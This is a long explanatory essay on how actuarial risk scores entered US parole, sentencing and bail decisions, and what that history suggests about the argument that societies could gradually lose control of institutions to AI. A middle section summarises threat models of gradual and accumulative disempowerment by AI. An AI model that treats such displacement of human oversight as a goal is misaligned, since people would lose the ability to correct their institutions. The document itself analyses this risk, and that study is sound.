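# Incremental Delegation to Risk Tools and the Loss of Human Control: Lessons from Criminal Justice, Insurance and Welfare

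## Risk tools and the argument that control can be lost step by step

An actuarial risk tool is a fixed rule, derived from past cases, that uses facts about a person to estimate the risk of a future event such as a new arrest, an insurance claim or benefit fraud. The resulting number or category is the person's risk score. Insurers have priced policies from tables of past cases for centuries. Researchers brought the method to American parole in the 1920s, and judges and welfare offices have since adopted similar tools. Each adoption moved all or part of a decision from a person to a tool, which is known as delegation. Offices usually delegated because they had too many cases, inconsistent decisions or too little money. Some AI researchers now argue that many such transfers, each sensible to the office that makes it, could together leave people unable to control their own institutions once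 far more capable systems take over the work. The history of risk tools since the 1920s offers evidence on how such delegation proceeds.

### Scoring one person

Suppose a parole office uses the invented table below to score Daniel, a 23-year-old prisoner. He has two earlier convictions and went back to prison after breaking the terms of an earlier parole. He has no job waiting, but his family is willing to house him.

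| Item | Points available | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 40 or over: 0; 25 to 39: 1; under 25: 2 | 2 |
| Earlier convictions | none: 0; one or two: 1; three or more: 2 | 1 |
| Returned to prison from parole | no: 0; yes: 2 | 2 |
| Job waiting | yes: 0; no: 1 | 1 |
| Family support | yes: 0; no: 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 8 | 6 |

The total means little until someone looks up how earlier people with the same total fared. *What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, has a teaching example with a scale that also runs from 0 to 8. In it, 60% of the people who scored 6 reoffended, and that group rate serves as the prediction for anyone with the same score. The guide also puts a score of 6 in a high-risk band where, on average, 80% reoffended. Daniel's risk is therefore 60% or 80%, depending on whether the reader compares him with others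 who scored 6 or with everyone in the band.

Thresholds set where each risk band begins. The guide classes scores of 0 to 2 as low, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 to 8 as high. It says agencies have little empirical guidance on where to set these thresholds, and advises them to consider how many high-risk people they have the resources to supervise. An office short of parole officers might start the high band at 7. Daniel would then be a moderate risk, though neither he nor the statistics had changed.

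The recommendation is the action that policy attaches to a score, such as "release" or "investigate". American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial keep the score and the recommendation visibly separate. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool uses nine factors, including age, pending charges and missed court dates, to produce a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another for new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each local court system must then write its own matrix to match scores with release conditions. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the cells for the highest scores read "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions" until April 2023, when officials relabelled them "PML 4", the top level of pretrial monitoring. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that they did so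 because nobody had intended the tool to recommend detention, and that supervision levels did not change. About 18% of the study's 22,387 cases, all involving people released before trial, fell in the relabelled cells. A judge's departure from the matrix's recommendation is called an override.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that 10,000 people are at home awaiting trial and that police will arrest 2% of them, or 200, for a violent crime. A tool flags 70% of those 200 and correctly clears 70% of everyone else. That gives 140 correct flags and 2,940 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged people go on to a violent arrest. People who won't be arrested outnumber those who will by 49 to 1, so even a moderate error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Where 30% of people reoffend, the same tool produces 2,100 correct flags and 2,100 false ones, so half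 of the flagged people reoffend. The two cases differ only in the base rate, which is the share of people to whom the event happens.

A low base rate also makes the tool seem better than it is at identifying people who are safe to clear. In the 2% example, 99% of the people the tool clears are not arrested for a violent crime, but clearing all 10,000 people without any tool would be right 98% of the time.

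Real pretrial figures are similar. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* quotes Sharlyn Grace of the Chicago Community Bond Fund on people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Of those with a violence flag, 1% were rearrested for a violent offense, compared with 0.5% of those without one. The flag marked a doubled risk, but 99% of the people flagged were not rearrested for a violent offense. (These figures exclude defendants whom judges kept in jail, who may have been more dangerous.) The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) reports that 1% of people released in Washington, DC, were arrested for a violent offense. At that base rate, even a tool that correctly classified 90% of the people later arrested for violence and 90% of everyone else would be wrong about eleven of every twelve people it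 flagged.

Violence is more common among patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals, and high-risk ratings are more often correct there. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) found that, in the few studies that reported the figure, between 30% and 74% of patients rated high-risk went on to reoffend violently. The paper also pooled estimates of the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. These ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Of the 50 studies, 49 had a high risk of bias.

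How much a false alarm matters depends on what the tool recommends. If a flag leads to a text message reminder, 2,940 false alarms do almost no harm, but they are the most important fact about the tool if a flag leads to jail.

### The case for the formula

People raise false alarms too. The usual alternative to a tool is clinical judgment, a decision-maker's own assessment made without a fixed formula. The classic comparison of the two is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, and that the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. The studies included one of parole in 1920s Illinois.

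In another study, a clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation to forecast the first-term grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. The university's counselors did no better than the clerk, although they had the same two numbers plus an interview, further tests and an eight-page form that the student had filled in. A study of 543 freshmen bears more directly on overrides. Counselors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the equation, though the result was of borderline significance.

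Meehl acknowledged the limits of this evidence. Nearly every study concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis; little was known about how skilled the clinicians were; and some researchers had tested an equation on the same people they had used to derive it. Later work mostly supported his conclusion. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) summarizes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The first, by Grove and colleagues (2000), covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two methods were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6%. The second, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favored statistical methods and 10% favored clinicians.

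In criminal justice, the evidence that risk tools outperform unstructured judgment was for a long time weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews and found that none had directly compared the two, and that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then pooled 31 studies that did, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, and the advantage remained after allowing for bias in the studies.

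So the advantage is real but often small. Even when a formula is no more accurate, though, an agency has reason to choose it, because it costs less and treats like cases alike. Meehl also saw a moral reason, writing in 1986 that it was unsound ethics to forecast less accurately while charging the taxpayer ten times as much. An agency that reasons this way is making a locally rational adoption, one that serves its own goals and constraints, whatever the effect on the wider system.

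### Why averages favor rules

Recht accepts the finding and traces it to the terms of the contest. Meehl confined himself to questions with a few possible answers, gave the clinician and the formula the same recorded data, and judged both by average success. Under those terms one can work out the best forecast. Sort people into groups whose recorded data are identical, and let *q* be the share of a group to whom the event happens. Nothing in the data separates the members, so all of them must get the same forecast *p*, and the group's average penalty is

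*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0)

where S(*p*, 1) is the penalty for forecasting *p* when the event happens and S(*p*, 0) the penalty when it does not. The best *p* depends only on *q* and on the choice of penalty. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a common choice called the Brier score, the best forecast is *q* itself. In Daniel's group, where *q* is 0.6, forecasting 0.6 for everyone costs 0.24 per person. A confident forecast that all of them will reoffend costs 0.40. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": the choice of yardstick settles which procedure wins.

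Meehl had anticipated the objection that a clinician may know something the table leaves out. If a table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, a clinician who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will rightly put the chance close to zero. Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians are right when they declare an exception, so that exceptions are also judged by their average accuracy.

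The derivation shows only that the best forecast from a given set of data is a statistical one. An actual tool may rest on poor items or outdated rates, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after losing their accuracy. The proof also does not cover a person who knows something the data omit. Whether existing tools beat existing officials is an empirical question, and studies mostly favor the tools. Recht's more lasting point is that discretion narrows once an agency agrees to judge decisions by their average. Officials must then justify any departure from the rule in terms of averages, and benefits that nobody recorded are not counted. Practitioners who routinely defer to a formula may also lose the expertise to work without it.

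### From single tools to whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from single offices to civilization. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if machines never suddenly seize power. Their argument has six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly deliver what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
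2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both forms of control weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
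5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies turn wealth into political influence and political influence into more wealth.
6. If the systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

Implicit control is the less familiar idea, and most of the argument depends on it. A government that lives on taxes needs productive citizens, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and the officials who carry out laws can soften them, delay them or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on their citizens, as an indication of what happens when that need weakens. On a smaller scale, a parole officer who overlooks Daniel's missed appointment exercises this kind of control. A rule that every missed appointment must be reported removes it without a vote.

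People can lose control in this way without anyone planning it. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not, governments want cheaper and more predictable administration, and employers stop training people for work they expect to automate. For a time the results could look good, with less crime and better services. Elections and oversight boards could continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems what the law was and how to write it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI alone. An official working with a risk score is a simple version of such a team.

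*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a related path that ends in collapse. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, interact and weaken a society's resilience until a further shock causes irreversible failure. Both accounts have met objections, including a critique of their mechanisms in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

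### Who holds control, and what losing it would look like

Control here means the ability to understand, change or stop a decision-making process. At least four groups can hold it, and adopting a tool may shift it from one group to another. For example, when an agency replaces a parole officer's judgment with a risk-score threshold, discretion moves from the officer to the agency's leaders.

Front-line officials, such as judges, caseworkers and parole officers, have control if they can see the basis for a score and override it. Signs that they have lost control would be that they follow a score even when the case file shows it is wrong, face penalties for overrides, or cannot explain a decision to the person it concerns. A low override rate is weaker evidence, since officials may simply agree with the tool.

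Agency leaders choose the tool, the threshold and the recommendation. Bernalillo County's relabelled matrix is a small example of this control. Leaders would lose it if a vendor withheld the formula from them, if they could not change a threshold without the vendor's consent, or if they could not drop a failing tool. The last condition is lock-in, where dropping a tool would burden the agency more than keeping it. Lock-in usually reflects a lack of fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and legal powers needed to decide without the tool.

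The clearest sign that courts and legislatures had lost control would be a ruling or statute that changed nothing in practice. Another would be that judges or lawmakers could not get the information they needed to review a tool, or had to rely on its operator's assurance that it worked.

The people affected have control to the extent that they can learn that a score exists, correct the facts behind it, and appeal to someone who can change the result. As voters or customers, they may also be able to reject the arrangement altogether. Evidence that they have lost control would include secret scores, corrections that never reach the tool, and appeals that almost never change the result. The comparison with earlier practice is important here, because a prisoner facing a parole board that gave no reasons had little control even before risk tools were introduced.

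None of these losses need be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. A parole board that delegates Daniel's case to a table is far from meeting this standard if it keeps officers who can assess a prisoner themselves and the legal power to scrap the table.

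## Parole and prison scores in the United States

In the decades around 1900, most American states adopted indeterminate sentences, in which a judge set a wide range of years and a parole board decided when within that range to release the prisoner. Reformers hoped that boards would fit each punishment to the person. In the mid-1920s Illinois had more than 7,000 prisoners, and a supervisor with three assistants was responsible for all their paroles. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, describes how these officials spent two or three minutes with each prisoner they saw and read little beyond the prosecutor's statement and a summary of the case. The files were so jumbled that a researcher often needed a day, and sometimes three, to put one in order.

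In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount that after prisoners murdered a deputy warden during an escape in 1926, police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. The state asked a group of academics to study the system. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, produced the first risk score that an American parole board used.

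However, the score did not simply replace the two-minute interview. In 1927, before Burgess reported, the legislature enlarged the board to ten members. Its chairman told the researchers that the board now almost always spoke to a prisoner at least three or four times before a final parole.

### Burgess's table

Burgess took 1,000 consecutive parole cases from each of three Illinois institutions, working backward from the end of 1924 so that every man had been out for at least two and a half years. He calculated how often men with each characteristic had violated parole. He then scored each man on 21 factors, giving him one point for each factor on which men who shared his characteristic had violated parole less often than average. Factors as different as criminal record and the size of a man's home community counted equally. The violation rate was 1.5% among men with 16 to 21 points and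 76% among those with 2 to 4.

The contrast would probably have been smaller among new prisoners, because Burgess tested his table on the same 3,000 men he had used to build it. Some of his categories were also questionable. One factor, "social type", used labels such as "hobo", "ne'er-do-well" and "farm boy". Men labelled drug addicts had a violation rate of 4.3% at one prison and 83.3% at another, while recent immigrants had rates of 36.8% and 4.0% at the same two prisons. Such large differences suggest that some groups were tiny or that staff applied the labels inconsistently.

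Burgess wrote that a man with even odds of violating parole need not serve his maximum sentence, but that officers should take unusual care in placing and supervising him.

The Illinois board began using the table in 1932–33. A 1933 law provided for sociologists and actuaries, who wrote a forecast for each man the board considered. The board still made the decisions. The state expected these specialists to keep improving the tables. They did research, but according to a history that Stevenson and Cox cite, the method in use stayed the same at two prisons from 1934 until at least 1940, and at the third into the 1950s.

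### The dispute over eugenic roots

Stevenson and Cox argue that these early scores grew out of eugenic criminology, which blamed most crime on inborn defects and favored confining people thought to have them, partly to stop them having children. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, served on the board of its journal, and co-wrote a textbook that reprinted a call to segregate "defective" people during their reproductive years. His factors included mental age and the father's nationality. Prisoners were supposed to be released when they had reformed, but only one factor, their punishment record in prison, could be read as a measure of reform. Stevenson and Cox conclude that the table ranked men by a criminal propensity thought to be fixed by the time of sentencing.

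Other historians see the Chicago sociologists as opponents of eugenics. In their account, Burgess and Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, believed that society made people criminals. Some of Burgess's results also did not fit well with eugenic rankings of nationalities, which usually put northern Europeans at the top. He found the lowest violation rates among recent immigrant groups such as Italians, Poles and Lithuanians, and the highest among the Irish, British and Germans.

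The evidence about Burgess's motives is circumstantial, and Stevenson and Cox call his membership and his endorsement of a leading eugenicist typical of the time. Their evidence from the contents of the table is stronger. Whatever Burgess believed, the board could learn very little from his score about whether a prisoner had changed. Stevenson and Cox do not think these origins discredit modern tools, but they ask whether the label "high risk" can revive the old idea of a born criminal.

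### From prediction to consistency

Other states were slow to follow. As late as 1961, only one state besides Illinois used statistical prediction in parole decisions. Harcourt attributes the delay to a lack of money rather than a lack of interest.

By the 1970s, a major complaint about parole was that boards treated similar prisoners differently. Members of the federal parole board in Washington had been deciding cases by passing the file around until two agreed. According to the U.S. Parole Commission's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003), the board obtained a grant in 1969 for a three-year study of its decisions, and in October 1972 it began testing explicit guidelines at five prisons. It applied them to all federal parole decisions by the end of 1973, and a 1976 law required guidelines and written reasons for denial.

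The new system did not save money. The board's budget rose from about $500,000 in 1965 to just over $2 million in 1974, partly to pay for the reorganization that included the guidelines, and its staff grew from 48 positions to 125. The board therefore delegated part of its judgment to a score while expanding its own capacity to hear cases.

The guidelines used a new tool called the Salient Factor Score. Hoffman and Beck built it from the records of 902 people released from federal prisons in early 1970 (*Parole Decision-Making*, 1974). They compared 66 background variables with what happened to each person over the next two years. An outcome was favorable if the person had no new sentence of 60 days or more, no return to prison for breaking release conditions and no outstanding warrant for absconding. They kept nine items and, on ethical grounds, rejected some others that predicted well,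 including arrests that had not led to a conviction.

They also kept Burgess's method of simple addition but gave two items slightly more weight. Earlier studies had found that more elaborate formulas fitted the original sample better but were no better at predicting outcomes for new people. Simple sums also made clerical mistakes less likely, and such mistakes can harm a prisoner as much as a flaw in the formula.

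Hoffman and Beck then tested the score on 1,581 other people. The share with favorable outcomes rose from 55% in the lowest band, labelled "poor", to 68% and 79% in the middle two and 91% in the highest. The score separated groups well, but most people had favorable outcomes even in the lowest band.

### One case on the federal grid

In *Federal Parole Guidelines*, Hoffman (1975) gives the example of a man who committed a $10,000 forgery and scored 6 out of 11. On this scale, unlike Daniel's, a high score means low risk. The table shows one set of answers that would add up to 6.

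| Item | Points available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | none: 2; one or two: 1; three or more: 0 | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations | none: 2; one or two: 1; three or more: 0 | 1 |
| Aged 18 or over when first committed to custody | 1 | 1 |
| Current offense did not involve auto theft | 1 | 1 |
| No parole revoked and no new offense on parole | 1 | 1 |
| No history of heroin or opiate dependence | 1 | 1 |
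| Finished high school or an equivalent | 1 | 0 |
| Worked or studied for six months of the last two years | 1 | 0 |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 11 | 6 |

The board's hearing examiners then used a grid with six rows for the seriousness of the offense and four columns for the score. A $10,000 forgery counted as moderate, and a score of 6 fell in the "good" column. For that combination, the grid gave a range of 16 to 20 months in custody, assuming good behavior. The forger had served 12 months, so the examiners scheduled a review for six months later, when he would have served 18.

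The last three items, which cover a prisoner's circumstances, could greatly affect how long he served. With a diploma, a recent job and a family to return to, the man in the table would have scored 9. His range would have been 12 to 16 months, and the examiners could have released him at once without departing from the guidelines.

The ranges themselves were policy choices, since the statistics did not establish that a forger with a score of 6 should serve 16 months rather than 10.

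Examiners could override the system by replacing the score with their own assessment of risk, or by accepting the score and choosing a date outside the range. They had to give written reasons for doing either. In another of Hoffman's examples, a man involved in multiple auto thefts scored 4 and had a range of 26 to 32 months. The examiners held him longer because he had taken part in a large criminal conspiracy and had recently broken prison rules twice.

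In the first half of 1975, examiners departed from the guidelines in 16.2% of 5,993 initial hearings, or about 970 cases. They chose an earlier release date in 8.7% of hearings and a later one in 7.5%, so they were still using their own judgment in both directions. The other 83.8% were recorded as following the guidelines, but that figure slightly overstates agreement because it includes cases in which the court's sentence left the board no choice.

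The safeguards were strong. The board published its scoring items and grid and invited public comment. A prisoner denied parole received an item-by-item score, the range that applied and written reasons within 15 working days, and could appeal in two stages. The board's policy was to review the guidelines every six months. Individual examiners lost some discretion to the board's leaders, but prisoners could now check the decision and courts had a written record to review. The system guarded against hidden or arbitrary judgment clearly better than the Illinois board of the 1920s had.

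### What outlived parole

Maine abolished parole in 1975, Illinois ended parole release in the late 1970s, and by 1996 more than ten jurisdictions had done the same. In 1984 Congress passed a law that ended parole for federal crimes committed on or after November 1, 1987, and created a Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for judges instead. According to the U.S. Parole Commission, Congress did this largely because the parole guidelines had worked well.

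The 1984 law scheduled the Parole Commission's abolition for 1992, but some prisoners sentenced under the old rules would still be in custody then, and removing their chance of parole would have raised a serious constitutional problem. Congress postponed the abolition in 1990, 1996 and 2002. In 1997 it also made the commission responsible for prisoners from the District of Columbia.

The range of factors used in scoring narrowed over the same period. Burgess had used 21 factors, many of them about a man's background. The first California parole score had only four, including prior commitments and race. By 2002, the Salient Factor Score consisted of six criminal history items (U.S. Parole Commission, 2002). It no longer included education, employment, family plans or drug use.

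This had advantages, because convictions are recorded by courts and police and are easier to verify than a plan to live with one's children, and prisoners no longer lost points for having been out of work. But a criminal record reflects where police look as well as what people do, which contributes to what Harcourt calls the ratchet effect. Prisoners also cannot improve their past record by anything they do in prison.

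### The sentencing guidelines

The federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987, also use a grid, with 43 offense levels and six criminal history categories. According to Harcourt, the Sentencing Commission first tried a far more detailed system but abandoned it as unworkable. With its deadline close, it started with average past sentences, drawn from detailed records of about 10,500 cases, and then raised the penalties for violent crimes and drug offenses. The prison terms therefore reflected both past practice and political choice, and only the criminal history score had a basis in prediction research.

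The commission borrowed that basis from existing tools. Maxfield, Harer and colleagues (2005), in *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*, explain that it lacked the time and resources to test a new measure. It adapted parts of the Salient Factor Score and added an item on violence from another scale, expecting most of their accuracy to carry over. Parole examiners had used the score to help choose a release date within a sentence, but a modified version now helped to set the sentence itself. This is an example of use beyond the original purpose, in which an institution applies a tool to a decision that the tool was not built or tested for.

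The table compares the two measures as they stood in 2005.

| | Salient Factor Score | Guidelines' criminal history score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict reoffending | Predict reoffending and reflect blame |
| When officials calculate it | During imprisonment | At sentencing |
| Scale | 0 to 10; high means low risk | 0 upward with no limit; high means high risk |
| Prior record | Number of convictions and of commitments over 30 days | Up to three points per prior sentence, depending on its length |
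| Offense committed while under supervision | Loses a point | Adds two points |
| Age | Included | Left out on policy grounds |
| Violence | Left out | Can add points for some prior violent offenses |

Maxfield and colleagues compared the Salient Factor Score with the guidelines' score on a sample of US citizens sentenced in fiscal year 1992, whom they followed for two years after their return to the community. The Salient Factor Score ranked a reoffender as riskier than a non-reoffender 73% of the time, and the guidelines' score did so 70% of the time. When the researchers added an age component to the guidelines' score, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

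The borrowed score had kept most of its accuracy, and much of the loss came from a deliberate choice to leave out age. Older people reoffend less, but a commission that also wants to punish according to blame may have good reason not to give defendants longer sentences for being young. The harder problem was that a prior conviction now counted both as evidence of future risk and as a reason for more punishment, so improving the forecast could not settle how much weight the conviction deserved.

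The shift also changed who exercised discretion. Under the guidelines, judges ordinarily could not leave the range because of a defendant's education, employment or family ties. But prosecutors and defense lawyers could still negotiate over the charges and facts that determined the range. A study of three federal districts found possible evasion of the guidelines at rates from about 6% to 25% or more. Judges regained some discretion in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

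### PATTERN and the return of early release

The First Step Act of 2018 brought risk scores back into decisions about when people leave federal prison. It required a tool to assess everyone in the custody of the Federal Bureau of Prisons. The Bureau began using that tool, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), in January 2020.

PATTERN sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. It has separate scales for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. Eleven of its 15 factors, such as recent misconduct and completed programs, can change during a sentence. In that respect it reverses the long trend of relying more and more on criminal history. Its scoring rules are public, unlike those of COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner keeps the formula secret.

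The score affects time credits, which can move a prisoner sooner to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement. The law provides 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programs or activities, and excludes people convicted of certain offenses, many of them violent or sexual. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, explains that prisoners rated medium or high risk must petition the warden before the Bureau will apply their credits, while those rated minimum or low don't need to. A rating of medium rather than low can therefore determine whether someone leaves early.

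The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, hired outside consultants to check the tool. Its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the developers had miscoded some of the data behind the formula. Correcting the data changed 37 of 60 item weights and moved about 11% of men and 10% of women to a different risk level. Between 4% and 5% crossed the cutoff that affected time credits, though the pandemic had already cut back the programs through which prisoners could earn them.

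The published scoring sheets also contained typing errors, and the Bureau reassessed 1,745 people because of them. A further check compared scores that staff had calculated by hand with a computer's results for the same prisoners, and found different risk levels in more than 20% of cases. Hoffman and Beck had chosen simple addition in 1974 partly to avoid this kind of mistake.

The Bureau soon corrected the scoring sheets, but it kept the flawed weights until the Justice Department could approve a full revision. The department had documented the coding problems by January 2021, and the corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, came into use in May 2022. Officials could understand the tool and change it, but the change took more than a year, during which they knowingly used a formula with faulty weights.

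Version 1.3 predicts fairly well, ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender 75 to 79% of the time, depending on the scale and the sample, but its errors differ by race. The National Institute of Justice found statistically significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. The general scale overestimated reoffending by Black women by 6 to 7% and underestimated it among Native Americans by 12 to 15%, compared with white prisoners who had the same scores. For Black men, it showed no significant difference among people released in 2014 and 2015, but it overestimated reoffending by 2% for those released in 2016 and 3% for those released in 2017.

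The Act requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year, and by the fourth review the National Institute of Justice was still using outside consultants. Version 1.3 was still the latest in January 2026. Since August 2021, staff have no longer added up reassessments by hand. They press a button, and software draws the answers from the Bureau's records. This should remove many arithmetic errors, but it makes the result depend on records that are unreliable in places.

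GAO found mistakes in the Bureau's data on program participation, which matters because completing certain programs lowers a prisoner's score. It also found that only about 75% of the 57,902 people who entered federal prisons between June 2022 and March 2024 had their first risk assessment on time. A good score did not guarantee an earlier move, because the Bureau generally applied all the credits that prisoners had earned toward supervised release, but not those toward halfway houses or home confinement.

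The Justice Department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act expired in 2025, which may make it harder for lawmakers to follow these problems. GAO has recommended that Congress consider extending the requirement, because lawmakers may otherwise lack information they need to make decisions about the law.

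## Risk scores before judges at bail and sentencing

Judges had more independence than parole examiners or prison staff when risk scores were introduced. A legislature can require judges to consider a score, but in most American courts the judge still decides who is released before trial and, within legal limits, how long a convicted person spends in prison. Courts are therefore a good test of whether people surrender their judgment when given a score. On the whole, American judges have not. They have often overridden scores, and in both Kentucky and Virginia the scores lost influence over time. But Kentucky's experience also suggests that a recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it adds no new information.

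### Kentucky's default

Kentucky banned commercial bail bonds in 1976 and had state pretrial officers interview people after arrest and score them on a checklist. Judges could use the score or ignore it. By 2011 the officers were using a checklist that the state's Pretrial Services agency had built from Kentucky court data. The checklist assigned points for yes-or-no answers, mostly about criminal record but also about the current charge, a verified local address and means of support. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

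The judge usually received the result by telephone. Within 24 hours of the booking, an officer described the person and the alleged offense and gave the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge then set bail in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, so they could not correct a mistake in the checklist before the judge decided.

The state's jails and prisons had filled up between 2000 and 2010, and lawmakers wanted fewer people in them. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required judges to consider the risk level. It also made release without money bail the default for anyone at low or moderate risk. A judge had to give a reason to override the default, but a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

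The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a reform and measures how far later outcomes depart from it. About 90% of defendants qualified for default release, but only 29% received non-monetary release when a judge first set bail. Even if everyone released had qualified, judges overrode the default for at least two-thirds of the people it covered. By comparison, federal parole examiners departed from their grid in about 16% of hearings in 1975.

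The law changed judges' decisions for a time. Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Kentucky had replaced its own checklist with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013, so judges drifted back toward their old practice under two different tools. Stevenson also found that releases from jail rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and new offenses before trial increased.

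Lawmakers had tried to use the score to steer judges, but the judges largely kept control. This defeated the legislature's policy and left many defendants facing money bail that lawmakers had meant to spare them.

### The same predictions with a new recommendation

An interrupted time series measures the effect of a whole reform, so it cannot separate the effect of a score from the effect of the instruction attached to it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates the two using the Kentucky records.

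Pretrial Services did not change how it calculated risk between March 2011 and the middle of 2013, and judges could learn a defendant's risk level both before and after the law took effect. The law added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk but not for those at high risk, who therefore served as a comparison group. If judges used scores only to improve their forecasts, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions, because it was based entirely on a risk level they already had.

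Across about 131,000 cases, Albright found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges spared money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, after adjusting for the trend among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. These figures imply a higher rate of lenient decisions than Stevenson's 29%, perhaps partly because Albright's data end in June 2013, while Stevenson's include later years, when the effect was fading.

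Albright also compared people on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 had a recommendation for release.

1. After the law, lenient bail was 13.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it.
2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.1 points. Judges heard "moderate" instead of "high", and people just above the line were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction.
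3. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation itself. Only 16% of people with 14 points received lenient bail, so this was an increase of nearly half.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have asked for before. Albright estimated that judges had already consulted the levels in about 81% of cases, using the line between low and moderate risk, where no recommendation changed. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect from 7.6 points to 6.2. The gap before the law is also a rough estimate, because the records from that period cover only three months.

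The cutoff was a political choice. Before the law, judges had required no money in 32% of cases. A recommendation to require no money that matched their habits would have covered only people with fewer than 4 points. Lawmakers instead covered everyone with fewer than 14. They could have used the same checklist and forecasts to set a cutoff stricter than judges' past practice.

### Cover against blame

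Albright's explanation for the judges' response is that the recommendation protected them. In a simple model, a judge weighs two costs. Requiring money may keep the defendant in jail, and not requiring it may lead to a missed court date or a new arrest. The judge requires money when

*D* × (cost of a detention) < *M* × (cost of a mistaken release)

where *D* is the chance that a defendant with money bail stays in jail and *M* is the chance that a defendant without it misses court or is arrested again. The costs are those that fall on the judge's reputation. A release that ends in a violent crime looks like an error to everyone, but nobody can show that a person in jail would have behaved well outside it.

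Suppose *D* is 40%, *M* is 15%, a detention brings the judge 1 unit of criticism and a mistaken release brings 4. The expected criticism is then 0.4 units if the judge requires money and 0.6 if not, so the judge requires it. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and this halves the criticism for a mistaken release. The expected criticism for not requiring money falls to 0.3, so the judge no longer requires it, although the defendant is as risky as before.

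Albright cites some anecdotal support. During recent attempts at bail reform, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man freed on low bail killed six people, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. A recommendation for release protects a lenient judge from blame, but the Milwaukee case shows a more worrying effect, which is that a recommendation for detention exposes a lenient judge to more of it.

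The Kentucky data do not measure blame directly. Judges who felt bound by a statute, or who wanted to avoid the small effort of giving a reason, would have behaved in much the same way. It is clearer that better forecasting cannot account for most of the change.

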